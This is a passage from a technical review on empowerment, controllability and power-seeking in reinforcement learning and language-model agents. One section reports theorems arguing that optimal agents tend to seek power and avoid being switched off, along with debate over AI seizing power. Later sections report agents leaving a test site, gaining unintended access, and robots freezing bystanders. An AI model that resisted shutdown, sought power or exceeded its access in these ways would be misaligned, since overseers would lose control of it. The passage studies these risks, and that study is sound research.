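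Ji and colleagues found a similar conflict when they changed which states the classifier compares. In the survival game, SEE normally compares the state in which a skill begins with a later one, as the definition of empowerment requires. In the three continuous tasks, it compares a state from a random moment in the episode with a later one, because the classifier memorised the starting states in Ant. The skill may already have changed the state by that moment, so the estimate can include the skill's past effects as well as its control over what comes next. When they used this version in the survival game, the agent still unlocked many achievements, but its estimated empowerment collapsed.

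## A hill and two slot machines: control compared with reward maximisation

In the survival game, the tools that unlock achievements also give the agent more control, so an agent can gain one by seeking the other. The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a player must choose between two slot machines. The fixed machine has a single button and always pays 10 coins. The two-button machine pays nothing for pressing the left button and 1 coin for pressing the right. The fixed machine is better for earning coins, but the player can't affect its payout. A player who wants control over the payout therefore takes the two-button machine, which offers 1 bit, and gives up at least 9 coins a round.

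Before sitting down, the player can still bring about any of three payouts, so the empowerment over the next payout is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. That is more than either machine offers. An agent that seeks only empowered states would therefore put off the choice as long as possible and never win a coin.

### Reversing the sign of every reward

If the machines instead charge the amounts they used to pay, the player who wants coins moves to the two-button machine and presses the left button, which costs nothing. The player who wants control is already there and has no reason to move.

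PIC also stays the same if every return r becomes −r, because each new return has the same probability as the one it replaces. Neither the entropy of all the returns nor the average entropy for a given policy changes, so I(−R;Θ) = I(R;Θ). In CartPole, for example, the untrained networks of Furuta and colleagues had an average score of 0.141, on a scale from 0 for the worst return to 1 for the best. If the task were to topple the pole as quickly as possible, the same networks would score 0.859. PIC would be the same for both tasks, even though the networks would score far higher on the second.

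POIC breaks this symmetry because it measures how far each return falls short of the highest possible one. In the earlier task with returns from 0 to 1,000 and two equally likely policies that always score 0 and 10, POIC was almost zero. If the signs of the returns are reversed, the highest possible return is 0. One policy always achieves it and the other always misses it by 10, so at a low temperature POIC rises to 0.693 nats. PIC is 0.693 nats in both versions.

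POIC measures control rather than success. It is highest when half of the policies in the prior always succeed and the other half always fail, and it is zero when every policy is perfect.

### When a learner settles on one policy

Reward maximisation tends to produce that situation. Suppose a learner has two policies, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, and chooses the successful one with probability q. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it identifies the policy used, and the information it carries about the policy equals the entropy of the choice.

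| Probability of the successful policy | Average return | Information between policy and return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.056 nats |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.325 nats |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 nats |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 nats |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.056 nats |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

As the learner improves, the information rises and then falls. Once the learner has settled on one policy, its parameters no longer vary, so they cannot carry information. The agent has lost no ability, since the failing policy is still available and the channel's capacity is ln 2 nats in every row. A PIC of zero after training can therefore mean that training succeeded.

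A similar process can explain why PIC and POIC rose and then fell when Furuta and colleagues trained policies with an evolution strategy. That method moved only the centre μ of the prior and kept its spread fixed, so the parameters kept varying throughout training. The information can still fall because nearly all the policies near the centre eventually succeed.

The method's update rule also explains why information and learning speed can be related. On average, the centre moves in proportion to the average of (θ − μ) × R. If the return carries no information about the parameters, this average is zero and the centre only drifts at random. We can calculate both the information and this average for the five-state process with horizon 1. In the table, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and larger values of θ₁ make success more likely.

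| Centre of the prior | Average success rate | Rise in success rate per unit moved | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7% | 0.060 | 0.029 nats |
| 0 | 50% | 0.207 | 0.094 nats |
| 3 | 93% | 0.060 | 0.029 nats |

Learning is slow at −3 because almost every policy fails, and at 3 because almost every policy already succeeds. However, the relation doesn't always hold. If the return rose equally in both directions from the centre, the parameters would carry information about the return, but the average update would be zero.

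With horizon 3, Furuta and colleagues started from thirteen centres between −10 and 10. The agent learned fastest while the measures were high. In the benchmark tasks, POIC followed the rise and fall more closely than PIC, for example in Pendulum and HalfCheetah.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that the small HalfCheetah network kept a high POIC because its poor solution still left the return easy to lower, while the larger network's policies leaned towards maximising the return and so became "less controllable". This fits the slot machines, since a return counts as controllable if the agent can easily ruin it, but not if it is good whatever the agent does.

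### Adding control to the reward

A designer who wants both reward and control can add them together. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, train a policy π to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × ( α r(sₜ,aₜ) + β ln [ p(aₜ|sₜ₊₁,sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ) ] )

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The weights α and β set the importance of reward and control. p is the probability an observer would assign to the action after seeing the states before and after it. If the next state makes the action easy to identify, p is larger than π and the logarithm is positive. The average of this logarithm in a given state is the mutual information between the action and the next state under the current policy.

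Several known objectives are limiting cases:

| Setting | Resulting objective |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | Ordinary reward maximisation |
| α = 0, β = 1 | One-step empowerment, summed over the states the agent visits |
| α = 0, β = 1, γ close to 0 | One-step empowerment of the current state only |
| p replaced by equal probabilities for all actions | Reward plus the randomness of the policy, as in SAC |

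The objective is harder to optimise than ordinary reward because p depends on the policy. Leibfried and colleagues optimise it with two nested loops. The inner loop alternates between updating p and updating the policy, much like the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the outer loop updates the value of each state. They prove that the optimal values are unique and that the procedure converges to them.

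They also propose another way to combine the two aims. The agent learns the empowerment of each state in advance and then receives it as a bonus for being there. Suppose the slot machine player chooses a machine and then a button, only control counts, and there is no discounting. Under the original objective, the player takes the two-button machine two times in three, because the choice of machine also carries information and these odds make all three final outcomes equally likely. With the bonus, the player always takes the two-button machine, since it is the only one that offers a further choice.

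If coins count as well, a player with the bonus always presses the right button, because the bonus depends only on having the choice. The player picks the two-button machine over the fixed one only if a bit of control is worth more than 9 coins. The theory doesn't set this exchange rate, so the designer has to choose it.

Leibfried and colleagues varied the weights on empowerment and reward in a grid world with two rooms, a connecting door and a goal. With empowerment alone, the middle of each room and the door had the highest values, while corners and a dead end had low values. The goal also had a low value because reaching it ends the episode, so an agent that seeks control has a reason to avoid it. With reward alone, the cells near the goal had the highest values.

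The results on simulated robots were mixed. One method trained a policy on the combined objective and learned faster at the start in three pendulum tasks and in Ant. Another method added the bonus to SAC and improved its learning in Hopper and Humanoid, but not in every task. The combined objective beat the older algorithms PPO and DDPG in every task except Hopper, but did not consistently beat SAC. The main plots show the highest return reached so far, so they do not show any later decline. Leibfried and colleagues attribute the mixed results to tasks that reward states with low empowerment, and suggest changing the weights during training.

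### Climbing the hill and descending it

*The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, uses a hill to distinguish the same two ways of pursuing control. A robot that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, while one that seeks effective empowerment descends by a different route for each skill.

Neither policy targets a particular place. A reward maximiser that knows the reward is in the eastern valley goes straight there instead of climbing to the summit. Climbing makes sense for a robot that doesn't yet know which valley will matter. Salge and colleagues conjectured that this is why empowerment helps with many different tasks, and Ji and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem.

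In the theorem, the agent has already learned its skills when it finds out the reward of each state, and it can only choose among these skills. The rewards are random and independent, and follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. In the simplest version, their variance equals the number of states. Let J be the expected reward of the best skill, averaged over all possible rewards. A skill chosen without looking at the rewards earns zero on average, so J measures the benefit of being able to choose. For a finite number of states,

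J ≥ I(Z;S₊) / 2.02

where I(Z;S₊) is the information in nats that the skill Z carries about the later state S₊. Each nat of effective empowerment therefore guarantees an average gain of about half a unit of reward.

The proof compares any one skill with a random choice among all the skills. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two. Both earn zero on average, so the better one earns half the average gap between them. The gap depends on how far the skill's outcome probabilities lie from the average over all skills. That distance also limits how much information the skills can carry, so when the skills carry a lot of information, the gaps must be large and so must the best skill's gain.

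The guarantee is often far below the actual gain. If a robot can reach either of two valleys with certainty, J is 0.80 and the theorem guarantees 0.34. With ten valleys, J is 4.87 and the guarantee is 1.14. Ji and colleagues found that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

We also can't tell from a lower bound which of two states is better. In an example by Ji and colleagues, the agent can start from either of two places. From the first, each of two routes always leads to its own valley. From the second, each of three routes leads to its own valley 77% of the time and otherwise to one of the other two valleys.

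| | Two reliable routes | Three unreliable routes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.69 nats | 0.39 nats |
| Guaranteed gain | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Actual gain J | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An agent that seeks empowerment chooses the two reliable routes, although the three unreliable ones bring a higher average reward. This is partly because the variance of the rewards is 3 with three valleys and only 2 with two. If the variance were 1 in both cases, the two reliable routes would also bring the higher reward, with a gain of 0.56 against 0.55. But the reversal doesn't depend on unequal variances. If the three routes reached their own valleys 80% of the time, their gain would be 0.59 even with a variance of 1, with only 0.46 nats of information.

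### When more control brings no reward

The theorem fails altogether in continuous spaces. Suppose a robot has 1,000 skills, each taking it to a different point within a millimetre of the same spot. If the robot can distinguish all these points and γ is 0.99, the skills carry 6.84 nats. If the reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by less than 0.002. With a continuous range of skills, the information becomes infinite, but the expected rewards still differ by less than 0.002.

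Information depends only on whether the agent can tell two outcomes apart, whereas a smooth reward depends on the distance between them. Adding artificial noise, as Jung and colleagues do, keeps the information finite, but the size of the noise then determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

The other counterexample works even in a discrete space. The theorem assumes that the rewards of all states vary equally and independently. Suppose instead that the reward changes from day to day, but all the valleys always give the same reward as each other. A robot that can reach any of them has as much control as before, yet gains nothing by choosing between them. Ji and colleagues prove that such distributions can reduce the gain to zero, however much information the skills carry. In general, the guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance in any direction,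 so a single combination of rewards that never varies removes it.

This matters for designers because they rarely consider all rewards equally likely. Someone who builds a delivery robot knows it will have to carry parcels to doors, and control over other things may be useless to it. Restricting the outcome to what the task is likely to reward, as in the experiments with the ball and the inventory, reduces this problem.

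### Optimal policies that keep options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* approaches the same connection from the side of reward. It asks what policies that maximise reward have in common, and defines the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − r(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return an agent can get from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out r(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

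Power and empowerment often rank states in the same order, but they grow differently. Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of K states, where it then remains, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Power is the expected value of the highest reward, K/(K + 1), while empowerment is log₂ K.

| Final states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
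| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

Going from 10 options to 100 doubles empowerment but raises the expected reward by only 0.08. Power also depends on the distribution of rewards, so if only a dead end ever gives a reward, the dead end has the most power.

The main theorem avoids this dependence by covering all the ways to rearrange any reward function's values among the states. If one action leads to a set of final situations that contains a copy of another action's set, plus some extra situations, the first action is optimal (it gives the highest long-run average reward) for most of the rearrangements.

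The slot machines have three outcomes, and there are six ways to assign the payouts of 10, 0 and 1 to them. In four of these, the 10 is on the two-button machine, so a player who wants the most coins should sit there. The casino in the example uses one of the other two arrangements. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, because most rearrangements favour keeping options open but a particular reward function may not.

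The paper applies the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If the player dies, the game stays in one state forever, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of states. For most rearrangements of any reward function, dying immediately is not optimal, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score. The paper concludes that optimal agents would also tend to avoid being switched off.

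The result holds for finite environments with suitable symmetries. It counts every rearrangement equally, although designers choose a system's reward with some care. The paper also gives an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal and requires only that changing the agent's parameters can redirect its choice. For example, a rule might choose A if its parameter is 1 and B if it is 2 to 6. When B leads to more outcomes, five of the six settings favour the larger set. If the settings are equally likely, the parameter carries 0.65 bits about the choice. This second result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because its parameter carries no information about the choice.

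Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not show that AI systems would seize power from humanity. Even if power would help an agent achieve many goals, the agent may not sacrifice everything else it values to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals too, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would seek power to an extreme degree. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that many goals favour acquiring power, and that the idea is likely to predict behaviour better if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

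This objection also applies to inferring behaviour from empowerment. A state's capacity measures what an agent could bring about there, but the agent's goals determine whether it goes there and what it does.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

A reward maximiser that has settled on one policy has no remaining variation in its parameters, but the policy can still carry a lot of information about something else. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows the reward of each state but not what any action does. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. If the environment has n states with m actions in each, this reveals exactly

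n log₂ m bits

about the environment. With three states and two actions, for example, the observer learns 3 bits.

The proof starts from the number of policies that select one action in each state, which is mⁿ for m actions and n states. Suppose one of these policies is optimal in some environment. In every state where a second policy chooses a different action, swapping the effects of the two actions gives an environment in which the second policy is optimal. Each environment that favours one policy thus has a counterpart that favours the other, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows down the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. The result is the same for any reward function that is not constant, and for total, discounted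 or average rewards.

Controllability measures how much the outcome changes when the policy varies and the environment stays fixed. For this quantity, Harwood and colleagues instead vary the environment and let the optimal policy follow from it. If all actions in an environment have almost the same effect, the agent has almost no control, but its optimal policy still reveals the full n log₂ m bits because one action in each state is slightly better than the others.

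The figure also depends on a prior. Harwood and colleagues assume that all transition probabilities are equally likely, or at least that the prior treats all actions alike. For the ten-by-ten maze with five actions, the formula gives 232 bits, but only for an observer who does not know what the actions do. An observer who already knows that "up" moves the agent up, and only has to learn where the walls are, would usually learn less from the optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, has no memory and never chooses at random. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy carries if it is good but not optimal.

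## Language-model agents: estimating empowerment from transcripts

The agents discussed so far acted in simulators, where a state is a position or a list of numbers. A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation at each step, such as the contents of a web page, and writes its next action, such as "click the link to the order history". Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate how much information these actions carry about what the agent reads later. Their method, EELMA, needs only transcripts of episodes. They propose it as a way to evaluate agents without designing a test for every ability.

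### Why counting fails on text

In a small game, we can count how often each action in each state leads to each later state, and calculate the mutual information from the counts. This is unreliable with text, because the same situation can be worded in many ways. Suppose an agent visits a page 100 times and clicks each of its four links 25 times, and all four lead to the same place, so the agent has no control. If the destination is worded differently on every visit, each wording occurs once and identifies the link that came before it, so counting gives 2 bits. If the wording of the starting page also changes every time, each starting text occurs only once, with one action and one result, so counting gives 0 bits even if the links lead to different places.

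Binning returns, as PIC does, avoids this problem because a return is a number even when the agent works with text. But a return exists only if someone has defined a reward, and it doesn't show at which step the agent had control. PIC also requires policies with randomly drawn weights, and a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

### From text to an estimate

EELMA replaces the counts with a matching task for neural networks:

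1. Take a state s, the action a that followed it and a later state s* from the same episode, all as text.
2. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small trainable network shortens each list to 32 numbers.
3. Compute a score f(s,a,s*) from the embeddings. One network processes the state and action together, another processes the later state, and the score is the sum of the products of their outputs.
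4. Take 256 such triples and train the networks to score each state and action higher with their own later state than with the other 255.
5. Train a second score, f(s,s*), in the same way but without the action.
6. Subtract the second score from the first and average the result over the transcripts.

After ideal training, the first score is ln[p(s*|s,a)/p(s*)] and the second is ln[p(s*|s)/p(s*)], up to a constant. Their difference is ln[p(s*|s,a)/p(s*|s)], which averages to I(A;S*|S), the information the action gives about the later state beyond what the current state gives. If an agent clicks two links equally often and each leads to a different page, knowing which link it clicked raises the probability of the page it reached from 1/2 to 1, so the difference is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

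### What the contrast can guarantee

The training objective is called InfoNCE and comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a true pair x and y₁, and K − 1 alternatives y₂ to y_K drawn at random, it gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[ ln ( exp f(x,y₁) / ((1/K) Σₖ exp f(x,yₖ)) ) ]

The true pair's term is part of the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the bound cannot exceed ln K. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof of this limit. Suppose four equally likely actions each lead to a different outcome, so the true information is 2 bits. With K = 2, the best possible bound is 0.75 bits, because a quarter of the time the random alternative has the same outcome as the true pair. With K = 256, the best possible bound is 1.99 bits, well below the ceiling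 of 8 bits.

This ceiling can matter even though the estimates for websites are all below 1 bit, because it applies to the two scores separately. The first score covers everything that the state and action together reveal about the later state. If every page shows the name of the project the agent is working on, the current page alone may be enough to pick out the right later page from 256. Using the action then does little to improve the training objective. Larger batches raise the ceiling slowly, since a ceiling of 20 bits requires about a million alternatives.

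The subtraction also means that the estimate of I(A;S*|S) is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. I(A;S*|S) equals I(S,A;S*) − I(S;S*), and InfoNCE bounds both terms from below. If the estimate of the first term is 0.1 bits too low and the estimate of the second is 0.3 bits too low, the difference is 0.2 bits too high.

According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), even the best score is ln[p(y|x)/p(y)] + c(x), where the offset c(x) can be different for every x. Adding the same amount to all 256 scores for one x doesn't change how they compare, so training doesn't remove c(x). EELMA's estimate therefore includes the error c(s,a) − c(s), and Song and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE targets a different divergence from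 the one that defines mutual information. The paper changes the objective so that the scores estimate the probability ratio itself, which is what a method like EELMA needs.

Two text games are small enough that the estimates can be checked by counting. In Gridworld, the agent walks around a grid and moves boxes, and in the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods. Song and colleagues also had a language model freely reword the description of every state. The table gives the average estimates in bits.

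| Game | Counting, fixed format | EELMA, fixed format | Counting, free wording | EELMA, free wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

With free wording, EELMA still works in Gridworld, but in the Tower of Hanoi it misses almost all of the empowerment, and its average estimate is 0.27 bits too low. The main results, however, give a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits for the same case. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average error, so these figures are incompatible unless the two calculations use different states or weight them differently.

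### Information achieved by the agent's own behaviour

EELMA measures effective empowerment, the control that the agent's actual behaviour achieves. This isn't a capacity, because EELMA doesn't maximise over actions. Belikov calls such a quantity "on-policy empowerment" and notes that empowerment proper is a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. Effective empowerment also isn't controllability as defined here, because EELMA doesn't fix a prior over the model's parameters.

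A fixed habit therefore scores zero here too. Transcripts show only what the agent did, so an agent with administrator rights that it never uses can score the same as one without them, and a low estimate is no evidence that an agent lacks access. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes what an environment allows, what an agent believes is possible and what the agent can actually do, but has no operational definition for the last. In the two games, Song and colleagues also computed the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which is impractical on websites because the agent can type any text.

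The estimate also includes information that doesn't reflect influence. Suppose an agent is instructed to go either left or right. It first writes "left" or "right" in a notepad that nothing else reads, then goes that way. The note carries a full bit about where the agent ends up but doesn't affect where it goes. The goal causes both the note and the destination, and conditioning on the current state removes this correlation only if the state includes the goal. In Gridworld, the instructions contain the goal, but the observations list only the positions of the agent and the boxes.

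The theoretical argument for EELMA even depends on this common cause. Under several assumptions, including goals that are spread evenly over the states, Song and colleagues derive

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the agent's average reward over all goals, plus a bonus for randomness, and β measures how strongly its choices favour reward. The proof considers states so far in the future that the current action no longer affects them. The action is still informative because it reveals the goal, which shapes everything the agent does later. The theorem is therefore mainly about how well an agent follows its goals. It also allows β to differ between models, in which case a model with a higher estimate need not have a higher guaranteed reward.

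### How closely the estimates follow task scores

The main comparison in the games used 1,600 episodes of Gridworld with six boxes and 800 of the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, each with a random start and goal. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Qwen2.5. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward. It fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi when the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning.

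The test on websites used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of site. Four models attempted between 105 and 187 tasks on each of four sites. To get enough transcripts, the team added goals written by a language model, which counted towards the empowerment estimates but not the success rates. The table shows success rates and effective empowerment for the three models with published figures for each site.

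| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

On every site except Shopping, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and discounted reward, which gives less credit for slow successes. They found no clear relation on Shopping. However, they tested only four models per site, and chance alone would rank four models perfectly one time in 24. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the rank correlation is 0.39. That is higher than for any simpler measure they tried, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16), but it is not significant at the 5% level.

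The correlation also depends on how tasks are scored. Across the twelve combinations in the table, the published empowerment estimates have a rank correlation of 0.43 with discounted reward but only 0.10 with the plain success rate. On Reddit, o3 succeeded most often and had the lowest estimate. These figures are too weak to support the claim, in a summary on the study's conference page, that empowerment "reliably predicts" how well agents perform in web browsing and customer service. The three models also failed more than four fifths of the tasks on every site, so we can't tell from these results how EELMA would rank much more capable agents.

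The customer-service results come from τ-bench, in which agents handle requests using software tools. For an airline, the estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as the rewards. For a retailer, where the models solved only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the order was reversed. The pooled correlation of 0.71 does not show this reversal. With three models per domain, the correlation would still be 0.77 if the order were correct for the airline and reversed for the retailer, as long as every airline reward and estimate was higher than every retail one.

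### The embedding decides what counts as an outcome

The retail result was backwards because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages. If each message repeats the invalid order number, the agent controls the text without affecting any order. The embedding determines how much such differences count. Merging different later texts can lower an ideal estimate but never raise it. An embedding that treats "payment accepted" and "payment declined" as nearly the same would miss a difference that matters to the customer. EELMA also embeds the current state. Merging different current states can raise the estimate, because the embedding may drop a detail that influences both the action and the later state. Effects that don't appear on any later page, such as the deletion of a file that nobody opens, don't count.

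Accuracy also depends on the embedding model. On reworded Gridworld states, the error was 0.107 bits with an unchanged model and 0.056 bits after a light adaptation. Training collapsed when all of the model's weights were retrained. With the same adaptation, the best of three models had an error of 0.034 bits, still a quarter of the game's average value. For coding assistants, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead uses a pretrained language model to assign probabilities to future text.

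Song and colleagues call the measure goal-agnostic because it requires no scoring rule. But the agents they tested had goals, and much of the variety in the agents' actions came from those goals, so the same agent could get a different estimate with different goals. The measure also cannot distinguish useful from irrelevant control. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in about 40% of its episodes, often for the real Reddit, and this inflated its estimate. An evaluator could restrict the outcome to relevant parts of the text, such as the order records, but would then have to decide what is relevant for each kind of task.

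More transcripts reduce random error but don't solve these problems. The estimates settled after about half of the data, but they could still be wrong.

### Logging in

Effective empowerment may be more useful for finding important moments within an episode. In a modified version of the shop administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before it could do anything else. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 episodes, while GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

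Averaged by episode, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The difference was clear for passwords but not significant for usernames, partly because there were only 22 invalid usernames. The estimate detected the agent's new access even though a valid login had no reward of its own and no rule mentioned passwords. Song and colleagues suggest using the estimate to flag agents that gain more access than intended.

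The true information is never negative, so the negative average must be an error. Its size is about a third of the score for valid logins. The team also compared login attempts it had already identified. Someone monitoring an agent would need to know how many ordinary clicks score just as high, since a measure that flags every menu would be of little use.

### Estimating the maximum from recordings

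In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the maximum that EELMA leaves out. They call EELMA the closest earlier work and adapt it to simulated robots with continuous actions. In a maze and a ball-kicking task, the adapted version was noisy and showed only coarse trends. This was not a replication on text. Garg and colleagues also had no true values to compare with, so they judged the maps of estimated empowerment by whether it was high where they expected it.

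Their own method uses recordings to learn where each of 50 skills would lead, and improves the skills so that their results are easier to tell apart. It links recorded transitions instead of running the skills in the environment, so a skill can combine parts of different episodes. The empowerment estimates were high at junctions in the maze and near the ball, and low at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random place. Using the estimates as an exploration bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and did not harm it in the other four.

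The method still depends on what the recordings contain. In one dataset, the robot almost always dribbled when it was near the ball. A penalty keeps the learned skills close to recorded behaviour. When this penalty was made ten times stronger, the estimated empowerment dropped at the ball, where the robot has the most options. With a weaker penalty, the estimate peaked at the ball again, but the skills relied more on predictions about actions the robot had rarely taken there.

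## A person helped by a robot: influence compared with the ability to reach goals

A robot that unlocks a door gives the person behind it more places to go. The person is now the agent whose control we measure, and the robot is part of the channel between the person's actions and what happens next. Suppose that in state s the person takes action a, and the robot takes action b with probability π(b|s). The probability of the next state s′ is then

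p(s′|s,a) = Σ π(b|s) p(s′|s,a,b), summed over the robot's actions b

Changing the robot's policy π changes this channel, so a designer can train a robot to increase the person's empowerment.

Most assistants try to infer what the person wants. This can fail because people act inconsistently, change their minds or don't fit the assumed model of their behaviour. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that robots should instead keep people's empowerment high. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tried a version of this with real users. It replaced the channel capacity that defines empowerment with a proxy that is easier to compute, the spread of the final states that random actions lead to. The method could not outperform one that knew the person's goal, but it did not have to guess that goal.

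### Training a robot to give a person influence

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained robots to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ)

where Aₜ is the person's action at step t and S₊ is the state at a random later time. The robot's policy varies during training, but the formula takes the person's behaviour as it is. It therefore measures effective empowerment and not a capacity. The robot's reward is an estimate of this information, computed from the same pair of contrastive scores that EELMA later used for text.

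In the first test, a simulated person walks to a goal on a small grid while the robot moves blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method and *AvE* performed similarly. With five or more, the new method did much better, and *AvE* did worse than a robot acting at random. A greedy version that considered only the immediate gain in influence also did far worse than the new method, probably because freeing someone often takes several moves.

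The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitates human play took the person's role. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowering robot | Robot that infers the reward | *AvE* | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
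| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowering robot beat the random one by 21% to 40%. The other two methods did no better than the random robot, or only slightly better. In one episode, a second pot was nearly full, but the empowering robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, which made the partner's choice of pot matter more.

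Myers and colleagues also proved the inequality between effective empowerment and reward that Song and colleagues later adapted. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states and that the person can eventually reach every state. The second assumption excludes irreversible damage, which is one of the main things people would want a robot to avoid.

The method requires observing the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also warn that a person's goal may itself reduce their options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but a robot should not discourage them from having one.

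### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a follow-up with real participants, applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code. The next piece of text a programmer writes cannot carry more information about the finished program than the entropy of that text. Writing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little control, so the assistant should write it and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

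To train such an assistant, the team cut programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The training needed no user ratings, and the programs came from a language model.

The entropy is only an upper limit on control. If a variable's name is hard to predict, the assistant would leave it to the programmer even if the name doesn't affect what the program does.

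Eighteen people tried the trained assistant and an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant, a result that would occur by chance about once in 65 such studies. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, averaging 44 characters instead of 82, so the participants may simply have liked being interrupted less.

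Tests with a simulated programmer compared the empowering assistant with assistants trained to write short pieces of fixed length. The programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with the empowering assistant, which suggests that choosing where to stop matters. However, the threshold was about 80% in these tests and only 6% in the study with people, where pilot participants had preferred longer suggestions.

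### The person nobody asked

Myers and colleagues considered one person and one robot. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the robot is not trying to help. They sum the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode and subtract it from the same sum for a robot acting at random. If the difference is positive, the robot disempowers the bystander.

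They generated 100 layouts of a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of robot. In each layout, they trained one robot to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander.

| What the robot can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
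| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The robots harmed the bystander in different ways. One parked on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. Robots trained on the user's goal often froze a bystander who came near the user. Robots trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their estimate already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

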